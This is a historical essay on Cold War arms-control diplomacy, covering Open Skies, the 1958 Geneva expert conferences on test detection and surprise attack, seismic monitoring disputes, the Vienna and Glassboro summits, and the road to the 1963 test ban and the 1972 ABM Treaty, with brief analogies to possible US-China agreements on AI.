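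Players also learned the result after every round, and a mistake cost them little money. A government might not discover for years that its rival had secretly trained a dangerous model, and by then it might have lost a military advantage. It would probably demand more assurance than the Barcelona students who played the game. In Charness's experiment, greater risk made little difference to players who could send messages, but the range of risks was narrow and a typical player earned about $10.

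In some ways, talk is more useful to governments than to Charness's players, who were anonymous and had little reason to care about their reputations. Governments deal with each other repeatedly, and Fearon accepts that a reputation can make statements credible if similar situations recur often enough. Elections weaken this effect, as the end of the Biden talks showed, because a new president may not feel responsible for a predecessor's word. Several people also speak for a government at once and may contradict each other, whereas each of Charness's players received a single written message.

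Leaders may also judge sincerity better than the people in Bond and DePaulo's studies, since they have intelligence reports, advisers and several meetings to help them compare someone's words with their actions. Experience alone probably does not help much, because police officers and judges have done no better than students at detecting lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) notes another limitation, which is that these studies usually contain equal numbers of lies and truths, and people tend to believe what they hear. At Bond and DePaulo's rates, someone who heard nothing but lies would be right 47 per cent of the time.

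Farrell and Rabin mention a bargaining study in which people who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum for self-interested players, apparently because some told the truth when lying would have served them better. A government can benefit from a rival's honesty but cannot safely assume it. It can compare the rival's words with actions that are harder to fake, such as which experts it sends to the next meeting, whether a promised exchange takes place on time, and what information it provides after an accident.

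## Geneva, 1955 to 1958: a summit without agreement and two expert conferences

In July 1955 the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva and reached no agreement on arms. Experts from both sides met there in 1958 for two conferences. The first, on detecting nuclear tests, ended in an agreed report. The second, on preventing surprise attack, stalled over its agenda. All three meetings took place before the two sides had an arms agreement. Because the American records are now public, historians can compare what delegates said in Geneva with what American officials concluded in private.

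### Open Skies

Dwight Eisenhower had resisted his allies' proposals for a summit, according to a historical study at the Reagan Library. At Geneva, he made an offer that surprised even the British and French. On 21 July, in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint" of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. Under the plan, which became known as Open Skies, neither country could prepare a large attack unseen, and the two could go on to design inspections for disarmament.

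The Soviet leaders replied over drinks that evening. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded that the reaction of Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, was "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only confirm the fragmentary information each side's intelligence services already had. He wanted to reduce armaments first, but the American plan would leave them as they were.

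Equal access would have revealed more to the United States than to the Soviet Union. Suppose Soviet planners could already locate 80 of every 100 important American military sites from maps, newspapers and visits, while American planners could locate only 30 of every 100 Soviet ones. If photography revealed the rest, Soviet planners would learn of 20 sites and American planners of 70. The more closed society gives up more, even if both governments are sincere. The Soviet refusal was therefore weak evidence that Moscow was planning an attack, since a government with purely defensive aims might also have refused.

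An exchange of information about AI could be just as unequal, but it is less clear which country would lose more. The Chinese state is more secretive than the American one, but the leading American companies are more closed than their Chinese rivals.

A week after the offer, Eisenhower told his National Security Council that some Soviet leaders seemed to consider the plan serious, because the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, had promised to study it just before Khrushchev dismissed it. Khrushchev's remarks about inspecting ports and airports also suggested to him that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) also records the concern of John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, that the summit had blurred the "moral barrier" between the Soviet bloc and the West, and that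 Yugoslavia's leader was already saying he needed less American military equipment because the danger of war had almost gone.

In October Eisenhower offered to accept Soviet proposals for ground inspectors if Moscow accepted the flights. The Soviet government still refused, according to an official chronology in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents. Some Americans came to regret the proposal. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* argued that Washington had committed itself so publicly that it had given the Russians a bargaining asset. Governments did not sign a treaty on such flights until 1992 (Swissinfo, 2025), after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

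### The Conference of Experts

At the start of the 1958 talks on nuclear testing, the Soviet Union wanted to ban tests and then set up controls, while the United States wanted a working control system before it signed anything. On 31 March, just after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. Eisenhower called this a "gimmick" and proposed that scientists first study whether a ban could be monitored. Khrushchev at first refused, arguing that a test ban was a political matter.

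Khrushchev changed his mind in May, perhaps partly because Eisenhower had written, ambiguously, that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviets took this to mean that the talks were a formality on the way to a treaty. The Americans meant that the talks would show whether a treaty was feasible.

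The misunderstanding surfaced as soon as the conference opened on 1 July. For two days the Soviet delegates tried to make the West agree in advance that testing would end if the conference succeeded. They then asked for a day's delay, apparently to get instructions, and gave way. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, describes nearly everything that followed as technical.

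The scientists soon agreed that they could detect explosions in the air and the oceans from sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. Underground tests were much harder to detect, because only seismic waves reach distant instruments and earthquakes produce them too. To distinguish them, the experts relied on the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. To use this method, they needed clear signals from at least five stations.

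The number of stations depended on how small an explosion the network had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 staffed stations, called control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British scientists, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. This network would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

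Both sides recommended Penney's system in their report of 21 August but left open who would decide when to inspect. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted each case considered by a commission whose members would each have a veto.

#### What the Soviet concessions revealed

Before the conference, many American delegates thought Moscow wanted a ban that it could evade by testing in secret. Scoville reports that every Western representative he discussed this with changed his mind. The Soviet delegates had pressed for a network that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton, and a government planning to cheat would have preferred a less sensitive one.

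This argument is weaker than it looks, because the Soviets also claimed that about 100 posts would be enough. They wanted high sensitivity but did not offer to accept the intrusion it required. Their later concessions are better evidence. They accepted 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory, each with at least 30 staff, and the principle of inspecting suspicious sites. Three years after rejecting Open Skies, they also agreed that foreign observers could travel on Soviet aircraft collecting debris over the Soviet Union. Using Soviet planes on routes fixed in advance made the flights less useful for spying.

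Even so, these were experts' recommendations, and Moscow could still refuse to put them in a treaty. Scoville predicted that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a halt in testing rather than risk being caught violating it, and it did openly abandon the halt in 1961.

### The Surprise Attack Conference

The second conference opened on 10 November 1958. American officials had plenty of warning that it would go badly. In July Eisenhower's science advisers had told Dulles that surprise attack could not be studied "in a limited technical manner", according to a history in ICAAD's archive. In September the CIA's *Probable Soviet Positions at a Technical Conference* (1958) predicted that Moscow would treat the talks as part of its general position on disarmament.

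The United States nevertheless prepared for a technical study. William Foster, the chief American delegate, called the meeting a conference of technical experts and left disarmament out of his opening speech. Soviet broadcasters pointed out, in broadcasts collected by the CIA (1958), that he spoke of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack rather than "preventing" it. The Soviet Union had sent Vasily Kuznetsov, its first deputy foreign minister, with political demands. The two sides had come for different purposes, as the American and Chinese delegations would in 2024.

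The delegations never settled the agenda, and the conference did not meet again after it adjourned on 18 December. At the adjournment, Kuznetsov told reporters that the West had turned the conference into "a means of preparing a surprise attack", because Western control posts on Soviet soil would gather military information (N.Z. Press Association, *Conference at Geneva*). A Soviet statement circulated by the United Nations blamed the West for interrupting the work.

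Kuznetsov's accusation had some basis. American policy was to seek inspection as a way of regulating arms, and it mentioned the intelligence value of inspectors in the Soviet Union almost in passing. But that September, in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*, Minshull complained that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, wanted to base the American position on the intelligence value alone.

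#### What American officials learned

Foster thought the failed talks had shown what the Soviet Union valued, and so where Washington might bargain later. He told colleagues that Soviet secrecy was "a very valuable military asset" as well as a habit of mind. A missile base the enemy cannot find is about as safe as one protected by concrete. His account, published by the State Department, explains the Soviet rejection of Open Skies better than American officials did in 1955.

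George Kistiakowsky, a chemist on the American delegation, became increasingly worried while it was presenting papers in favour of inspection. He feared that inspection would expose the deployment, readiness and protection of American forces, which would help the Soviets if the system then failed to give warning of an attack. He also saw no way to monitor missile-carrying submarines. The delegation's scientists and officers came to believe that inspection made sense only if the two sides also limited their weapons, which was much closer to the Soviet position than to the one they had brought to Geneva.

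The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records this conversation and a complaint that Soviet experts, who had worked on disarmament since the end of the Second World War, could spot the weak points of an American proposal at once. Eisenhower agreed to set up study groups and a standing group of senior officials.

Some of the lessons were doubtful. The Soviet delegates had refused to discuss long-range missiles, and Kistiakowsky concluded that the Soviet Union already had an operational force, contrary to the best American intelligence estimates. Eisenhower accepted that this was possible but questioned how many missiles there were and how accurate they were. He was right to be cautious, because the Soviet Union deployed fewer such missiles than the United States until the late 1960s. Foster thought Soviet leaders strongly feared a reunified Germany, whereas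 Dulles had concluded in 1955 that they feared losing control of Eastern Europe. Both men were partly guessing, since the Soviet leaders had not answered when the Americans asked them directly.

### Why the first conference achieved more

The two conferences took place in Geneva within six months, and many of the same governments took part. They differed mainly in subject and in the people who attended.

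| | Conference of Experts | Surprise Attack Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 1958 | 1 July to 21 August | 10 November to 18 December |
| Subject | Whether a network could detect nuclear tests | How to prevent, or reduce the danger of, surprise attack |
| Western delegates | Mostly physicists and seismologists | Scientists and officers with a technical brief |
| Soviet delegates | Scientists and a senior diplomat | A delegation led by a deputy foreign minister |
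| Outcome | Agreed report | Deadlock over the agenda |

The experts who met in the summer could answer their question without deciding whether to ban tests. A Soviet scientist could admit that a detection method worked poorly without giving up his government's demand for a ban. At the conference on surprise attack, the delegates disagreed about whether the danger came from the weapons, which would then have to be removed, or from secrecy, which would call for inspection. Choosing an agenda would have meant choosing between the two governments' policies.

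Both delegations to the first conference included scientists who could discuss the details, but their diplomats differed in rank. The State Department sent only three fairly junior observers, while the Soviets brought Semyon Tsarapkin, one of their most senior diplomats. Tsarapkin's presence may even have helped, because some of the Soviet concessions were political and required Moscow's approval.

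The scientists could also check each other's claims. When the Soviets presented theoretical ranges for detecting explosions by sound, three Western scientists worked overnight on data from more than 200 observations and showed that the real ranges were much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western text with minor changes. For underground explosions, though, the scientists had data from only one test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier.

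### The new data of 1959

Eisenhower responded to the experts' report by proposing negotiations on a treaty, which began on 31 October 1958. He also offered to stop testing for a year, and the halt lasted almost three. During October, the United States had carried out more underground explosions in the Hardtack II series. American seismologists concluded from the results that the network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five.

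Dulles wanted to keep this information private and let the talks fail over the Soviet demand for a veto on inspections, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, in its series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Instead, the American negotiator told Tsarapkin about it on 5 January 1959. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, compared with the earlier estimate of 20 to 100.

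American scientists also had a new theory that a country could cheat by exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity. This might shrink the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviets asked why a government that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

Scientists from both sides met again in November and December 1959. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, used the transcripts to show how they reached opposite conclusions from the same explosions. Each side fitted a formula relating the seismic magnitude *M* of an explosion to its power *Y* in kilotons:

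- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a one-kiloton explosion, log *Y* is zero, so the magnitudes are 3.65 and 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than larger ones, so this difference greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year, and the Soviets eventually estimated 3,000.

Much of the dispute was about which measurements to use. The Soviets excluded readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where seismic waves are weak, and the Americans included them. They also argued about whether an American seismograph met the 1958 specifications. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but he found no American instructions to stress disagreement and no evidence in the transcripts that the Soviet scientists doubted their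 own arguments. Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of a test ban, was one of the two physicists who presented the theory of cavities. The scientists may have been honest but still influenced by how much they trusted the other government.

Neither side's method proved very reliable. Seismologists often could not tell which way the ground had moved first. But the American estimates were much too pessimistic. Romney had said that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, researchers had found that the true number was about zero. They had learned to compare waves that travel through the Earth with waves that travel along its surface. Surface waves are much weaker after an explosion than after an earthquake.

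### The road to the 1963 test ban

In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed banning tests only in the oceans and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. Khrushchev refused, saying that the Americans would continue testing underground and in space. In 1960 both sides accepted a treaty that would permit underground tests below a certain seismic magnitude, but the Soviets also wanted a moratorium on those smaller tests. The two sides also disagreed about how many inspections to allow in the Soviet Union. By 1961 the United States wanted 20 a year and the Soviets offered three.

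The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the Geneva negotiations ended the following January. The unenforced promise to halt testing had restrained American preparations more than Soviet ones. A panel led by Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preparation for the new tests during the halt. The American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case it looked like a plan to resume testing.

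The talks revived in 1962 because fallout from that year's record number of tests worried the public and the Cuban missile crisis in October made both governments more willing to compromise. Three American and three Soviet scientists had suggested at a Pugwash conference, an early Track II dialogue, that sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", could replace some of the foreign staff. The Soviets took up the idea, but the Americans wanted at least seven boxes in the Soviet Union and the Soviets would accept three. Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year, and Khrushchev offered two or three.

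On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not demand a moratorium on underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text in ten days. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. It did not cover underground tests or provide for control posts or inspectors. Each country would watch for violations with its own instruments.

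### Whether the experts delayed a treaty

Critics can argue that the Conference of Experts settled technical points that mattered little, while political disputes delayed a treaty for five years. The governments never built the monitoring network, and the treaty they signed did not need it. They could have agreed to much the same ban in 1959, since the experts had already found that tests in the air and the oceans were detectable. Khrushchev's first objection, that a test ban was a political matter, looks fairly sound in hindsight.

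The conference may also have made the politics harder. The experts agreed on a five-kiloton threshold using data from one explosion, which gave the Soviets a text to defend and made the American correction look like bad faith. More fundamentally, Richards and Zavales argue that scientists can estimate how many suspicious events a network will leave unexplained, but governments must decide how many they can tolerate. American officials often treated that decision as a scientific question.

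Technical work also seems to have moved the negotiations. In 1962, better earthquake records showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above the magnitude under discussion, rather than 100. Washington then reduced the number of inspections it wanted. Moscow did not raise its offer to match, probably because it objected to inspectors as spies, and better seismology could not change that. Kennedy faced a similar limit at home, where a comprehensive ban seemed unlikely to win enough Senate votes even if he and Khrushchev had agreed on a number of inspections.

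It is therefore hard to blame the experts for most of the delay. Their report led directly to negotiations and a long halt in testing, and their agreement on atmospheric tests helped make a treaty without inspectors possible. But they could not make either government accept the other's terms on secrecy. The dispute led the United States to greatly expand its research on detection, which by the late 1960s had reached the standard Washington wanted. By then the governments had set aside a comprehensive ban, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the early talks.

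## Vienna 1961 and Glassboro 1967: two summits without an arms agreement

John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev met in Vienna in June 1961 and quarrelled over Berlin. In June 1967, Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met in Glassboro, New Jersey, and disagreed about missile defence. Neither meeting produced a limit on arms. The Berlin Wall went up ten weeks after Vienna and the Cuban missile crisis followed in October 1962, and some writers blame the summit for both. In 1972, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which was based on an argument that Kosygin had rejected at Glassboro.

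### Vienna, 3 and 4 June 1961

In February 1961 Kennedy suggested an informal exchange of views with Khrushchev. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, encouraged him to go ahead even after the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April. Thompson had watched Eisenhower and Khrushchev together in 1959 and thought the personal contact had helped, according to the National Security Archive's *Tommy Thompson Kremlinologist* (2018). Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, disliked summits and in his memoirs called a meeting without an agenda "a sure prescription for disaster".

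Bogdanowicz (2025), in *The Kennedy–Khrushchev Vienna Summit (1961)*, compares Rusk's memoirs with those of Anatoly Dobrynin, who then ran the American department of the Soviet Foreign Ministry. Dobrynin recalled that ten days before the summit Khrushchev told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling body, that he planned to press the inexperienced president hard on Berlin. Only Anastas Mikoyan, a deputy premier, objected, warning that Khrushchev had left himself no room to concede if Kennedy proved tough.

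The American side had expected less. Rusk told NATO allies afterwards that the talks were a preliminary exchange, not a negotiation, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Kennedy's main theme was "miscalculation", the danger that one government would commit itself to a step the other felt bound to resist. He gave historical examples and asked that each side consider the other's position before acting. Khrushchev called the term vague. He said he could not guarantee that communist ideas would not spread, and that nobody could intimidate the Soviet Union. He seems to have taken Kennedy's warning about accidents as a demand that he stop supporting revolutions.

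Kennedy and Khrushchev argued most sharply over Berlin. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and American, British and French troops occupied its western half. Khrushchev said he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end the Western powers' rights in the city and give the East Germans control of the routes to it. Kennedy replied that Americans had fought their way to Berlin, and that no ally would trust American commitments if the United States let itself be expelled.

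Kennedy asked for a last private word after lunch on the second day. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Khrushchev offered an interim agreement that would let Western troops stay for six months. If the United States refused, he said, he would sign the treaty in December and meet force with force. Kennedy ended by saying that it would be a cold winter. In Rusk's memoirs, Kennedy first answers, "Then, there will be war, Mr Chairman." The memorandum does not include this reply, and Rusk is not among the four people it lists as present.

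The two leaders agreed only on Laos, where each government was arming a side in a civil war. Their communiqué supported a "neutral and independent" Laos and recognised the importance of a ceasefire. Agreement was fairly easy because both men thought Laos had little strategic value. The State Department told its embassies that the text committed Moscow in public but did not guarantee any change in Soviet policy. In July 1962 fourteen governments signed an agreement on the neutrality of Laos, but North Vietnamese troops stayed and the fighting soon resumed.

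Another of Khrushchev's statements proved false within three months. Kennedy told congressional leaders that Khrushchev had promised to resume nuclear tests when the United States did, but the Soviet Union resumed first, in September.

American officials disagreed about how the Vienna meeting had gone. The State Department told embassies that the chances of "dangerous misjudgment" should now be lower. Charles Bohlen, an adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Kennedy's general ability had impressed Khrushchev. But Kennedy told the journalist James Reston that the meeting had been the "roughest thing in my life" and that Khrushchev "just beat the hell out of me", according to Murphy's *Khrushchev pegged JFK as an easy pushover*.

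### Whether Khrushchev acted on a belief that Kennedy was weak

Kennedy feared that the Bay of Pigs and his performance in Vienna had shown a lack of resolve that Khrushchev would exploit (Debs, Powers and colleagues, *Roundtable 14-12*, 2023). Many later writers have concluded that he was right. A review in The Washington Times (2011) quotes Frederick Kempe's view that Kennedy's indecision over Cuba had given Khrushchev "valuable intelligence" about him even before they met. An Atlantic Council account of the summit links it to the Berlin Wall in August 1961 and to the Soviet missiles in Cuba the following year.

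A simpler explanation for the Wall is that East Germany was losing too many people. About 3.5 million had left by 1961, roughly a fifth of its population, and many of them were doctors, teachers and engineers. According to a history published by the CIA, the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, had been pressing Khrushchev with growing desperation for drastic measures to stop them. Khrushchev had hesitated because he feared how the West would respond. The Wall kept East Germans in but did not interfere with Western troops or their access routes. If Khrushchev had been sure that Kennedy would give way, he could have signed the treaty and let Ulbricht close the roads.

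On 7 June Bohlen said that a deadline announced at the Soviet party congress in October would show that Khrushchev's threat was real. Khrushchev instead withdrew his December deadline at the congress.

Khrushchev had the idea of a confrontation over Berlin before the Vienna summit. Kempe's *Berlin 1961* describes him as already fixated on the city when Llewellyn Thompson flew to Siberia to hand him Kennedy's invitation. He had given Eisenhower a six-month ultimatum on Berlin in November 1958, so he did not need to think a president was weak to threaten him.

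Two Soviet documents from that summer show more directly what the leadership thought, but they support different conclusions. The CIA's *Decree of the Central Committee of the CPSU Concerning the Vienna Talks* (1961) records that on 17 June the party's Central Committee praised Khrushchev for conducting the talks "in an aggressive spirit" and concluded that there should be "no illusions" about Kennedy's readiness to settle disputes. This describes Kennedy as a stubborn opponent, but the decree gave instructions for informing party officials and foreign governments about the talks, and its drafters may have left out any private contempt for him.

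On 4 August, nine days before the border closed, Khrushchev told the leaders of his East European allies that the adversary had proved "less staunch" than expected. The Wilson Center's *Excerpts from Khrushchev's Comments at Conference of First Secretaries* (1961) also quotes him as saying that Kennedy tried to frighten the Soviets and "then got scared himself". These remarks support the claim that he thought Kennedy weak, but they concern Kennedy's July speech, not Vienna, and Khrushchev also wanted to calm allies who worried about war. He told the same allies that Kennedy was a "light-weight" who barely controlled his own government, and that this made war possible. Kennedy's apparent weakness at home could therefore make Khrushchev more cautious as well as bolder.

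The link to Cuba is even harder to establish. Khrushchev had several other reasons to send missiles there, including fear of another American invasion and the large American lead in long-range missiles. *“Documentary Evidence” and Llewellyn Thompson’s Berlin/Cuba Assessment of Soviet Motives* (Zelikow, 2018) discusses the view of Ambassador Thompson's daughters, who wrote his biography, that Khrushchev hoped the missiles would "solve all his problems". A leader might gamble this way because he despised his opponent or because his own position was poor. Khrushchev also tried to keep the missiles secret until they were ready, which suggests he expected a reaction if Kennedy found out earlier.

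Bogdanowicz argues that Khrushchev failed to intimidate Kennedy, but that Kennedy did not see he was bluffing and overestimated his determination. According to Dobrynin, the Politburo had never considered fighting over Berlin, and Khrushchev was afraid of a war. Kennedy went home thinking war was possible, and in July he asked Congress for more than $3 billion in extra military spending. If Dobrynin is right, the meeting did harm by giving Kennedy a false idea of Soviet intentions. Any leader who tries to judge a rival's sincerity in person runs the same risk. But Dobrynin published his memoirs in 1995, and knowing that Khrushchev had not gone to war may have influenced his account.

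Notes of private Soviet meetings held before and after the summit would be the best evidence of whether Vienna emboldened Khrushchev. If it did, they should show him accepting risks after 4 June that he had rejected in May, and giving Kennedy's behaviour as a reason. Notes of the 1962 discussions of Cuba should also record an expectation that Kennedy would back down. If the notes focus instead on refugees, invasion and the number of American missiles, the summit probably mattered little. On the present evidence, Khrushchev did have a low opinion of Kennedy, but he seems to have held it before they met, and the Wall can be explained without it. Whether the summit influenced his decisions on Cuba remains an open question.

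### Why missile defences could lead to more missiles

By 1967 the Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow to destroy incoming warheads. In December 1966 the heads of the American armed forces asked Johnson to begin building a similar system to defend 25 cities, at a cost of about $10 billion over ten years. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, objected that it was "inconceivable" the Soviets would not respond.

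To illustrate his reasoning with small numbers, suppose that two countries, A and B, have 100 missiles each, and that B believes it can deter an attack only if 100 of its missiles would reach A. Country A then builds 100 interceptors, each with an even chance of stopping one missile.

| | Missiles B launches | Stopped | Reach A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has no defence | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A builds 100 interceptors | 100 | 50 | 50 |
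| B adds 50 missiles in response | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| B overestimates the defence and adds 90 | 190 | 50 | 140 |

B gets back to where it started by adding 50 missiles. If a missile costs as much as an interceptor, A has spent twice as much as B and gained nothing. But B cannot know how well the interceptors would work in a war. If it cautiously assumes they would stop 90 missiles, it will build 90 more, and A will face a heavier attack than it would have without a defence. The same reasoning applies to A if B builds interceptors.

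Defences can also make a crisis more dangerous. If A destroyed 70 of B's original 100 missiles in a surprise attack, B could still fire back the other 30. With 100 interceptors, A could fire three at each of those 30. All three would miss only one time in eight, so about four missiles would get through. The defence would halve the damage to A if B attacked first, but prevent nearly all of it if A did. B may therefore suspect that A is preparing to strike, and in a crisis it may fire early to avoid losing its missiles.

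### Kosygin's objections

Kosygin had heard the argument against missile defence before Glassboro. In London in February 1967, the British foreign secretary, George Brown, urged him to halt work on it "before things went too far". Kosygin said he fully understood that one side's defences encouraged the other to build new offensive weapons. He still thought the proposal wrong, and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) reproduces notes that British diplomats let an American official take from their record.

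Kosygin objected partly on moral grounds, since interceptors protect people and missiles kill them. He also predicted that governments that gave up missile defence would spend the savings on offensive weapons. In the example, A could buy 100 more missiles with the money it had meant to spend on interceptors, and B would then face 200 instead of 100. If both countries froze their missiles at 100 each and allowed interceptors, only 50 would get through. Kosygin was right that a limit on defences alone could leave both countries worse off, but defences would also save few lives if each side could keep adding missiles, as McNamara argued. Both arguments supported limiting the two kinds of weapon together.

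A limit on defences alone would also have been uneven. As Kosygin pointed out, the United States was doing less work on missile defence than the Soviet Union, but it was well ahead in offensive missiles. He could therefore see the proposal as a request to stop work on defences, where his country led, while it remained behind in offensive missiles. Chinese officials could similarly object to a limit on the most powerful AI models that left American chip controls in place.

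### Glassboro, 23 and 25 June 1967

Kosygin had come to New York for a United Nations debate on that month's Arab-Israeli war, and Johnson met him at a college about halfway between New York and Washington. Johnson wanted to set a date for talks on missile defence. Moscow had said three months earlier that it was willing to hold them, but had not followed up.

Johnson and McNamara told Kosygin several times that they wanted to limit offensive weapons too. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records that Kosygin said at lunch on the first day that he would agree with McNamara if the talks covered "the entire complex of the arms race". McNamara replied that this was his proposal. That afternoon, Kosygin said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Two days later he again objected that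 the Americans wanted to discuss only defences.

The Americans were puzzled. An American diplomat in Moscow, apparently Llewellyn Thompson, asked Dobrynin, by then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, about it and reported his answers in a letter to Rusk of 4 August (National Security Archive, 1967). Dobrynin thought there had probably been a misunderstanding. He said that opponents of an agreement could raise technical points that a diplomat could not dispute, which the writer took as a reference to the Soviet military and a sign of a long debate in Moscow. Dobrynin also thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara make his case at a crowded lunch, which broke up before he had finished. He had found McNamara much more convincing when the two of them spoke privately.

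Kosygin may also have understood the offer but been unable to accept it. Unlike Khrushchev in 1961, he shared power with other leaders in Moscow, and he probably could not have settled such a dispute on his own at Glassboro. Repeating an objection that the Americans had already answered would have let him avoid admitting that he lacked the authority.

On 25 June, Kosygin gave another reason for delay. When Johnson asked "when and where" McNamara could meet Soviet officials, Kosygin replied that talk of smaller military budgets was academic while the United States was fighting in Vietnam, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that day's lunch. Yet he also offered to return with a delegation of experts if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament. Earlier in the meal he had complained, unprompted, that ministries and other agencies were demanding more money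 than his three-year budget could provide, which was useful information for Johnson, who also wanted to spend less on weapons.

American officials left Glassboro unsure what Kosygin had accepted. Members of the National Security Council were still discussing the question eight months later, and Read seems to have compiled his paper from the records to answer them.

### From Glassboro to the ABM Treaty

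Johnson had postponed a decision on an American missile defence to give talks a chance. According to *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (Rostow, 1967), McNamara had by 2 August 1967 drafted a speech announcing a "thin" system, designed to stop a small Chinese attack. McNamara gave the speech in September and spent most of it explaining why a large system aimed at the Soviet Union would only speed up the arms race.

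On 27 June 1968, a year after Glassboro, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said his government was ready to discuss both offensive and defensive weapons. Johnson announced the talks on 1 July, at the signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two governments planned to open the talks with another summit that autumn. Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August, hours before the governments were due to announce the summit, and Johnson cancelled it.

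The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, during Richard Nixon's presidency. In May 1971 the two sides agreed to negotiate a treaty on missile defences together with some limits on offensive missiles. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each. A five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

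The governments had therefore linked the two subjects, as Kosygin had wanted. But the freeze did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and both countries later deployed thousands more. He had predicted that restraint on defences would not stop offensive forces from growing, and he was largely correct.

### Whether the summit, the scientists or the missile balance led to the treaty

Johnson did not persuade Kosygin at Glassboro, and the arms talks began too long afterwards for the meeting to be their main cause. But he was able to tell Kosygin in person that offensive weapons were open to negotiation, and American officials learned what they had failed to explain. The conversation with Dobrynin in August suggests that officials in Moscow kept discussing the subject. However, the two governments could have cleared up the misunderstanding through their ambassadors, who were already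 working on it.

Scientists had begun making McNamara's argument to Soviet colleagues before he did. At a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on how missile defences could feed the arms race. Their Soviet listeners responded much as Kosygin would in London. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, ran a smaller group in which American and Soviet scientists continued the discussion. In 1967 he described mutual deterrence as an "unpleasant code by which to live" that had nevertheless worked, according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021).

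Two political scientists give such contacts much of the credit. Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that a community of American strategists and scientists developed the theory of arms control, persuaded their own government of it and then passed the ideas to Soviet experts. In a 1999 book, Matthew Evangelista traced the influence of these meetings on Soviet policy. He argued that outsiders found it hard to reach the leaders of such a centralised state, but once those leaders adopted an idea, it could quickly become policy.

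Some of the scientists also had access to the president. Jerome Wiesner, who had attended a Pugwash conference in Moscow in 1960, took part in Johnson's discussion of missile defence in January 1967, according to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967). George Kistiakowsky also took part. The failed 1958 conference on surprise attack had convinced him that inspection had to be accompanied by limits on weapons.

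The effect of these talks is hard to separate from what Soviet scientists could work out for themselves. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the leadership urging it to accept the American proposal on missile defence. He had not attended Pugwash conferences and knew the subject from his secret work. Hearing the argument was also not enough to secure agreement, since Kosygin understood it in February 1967 and still rejected it.

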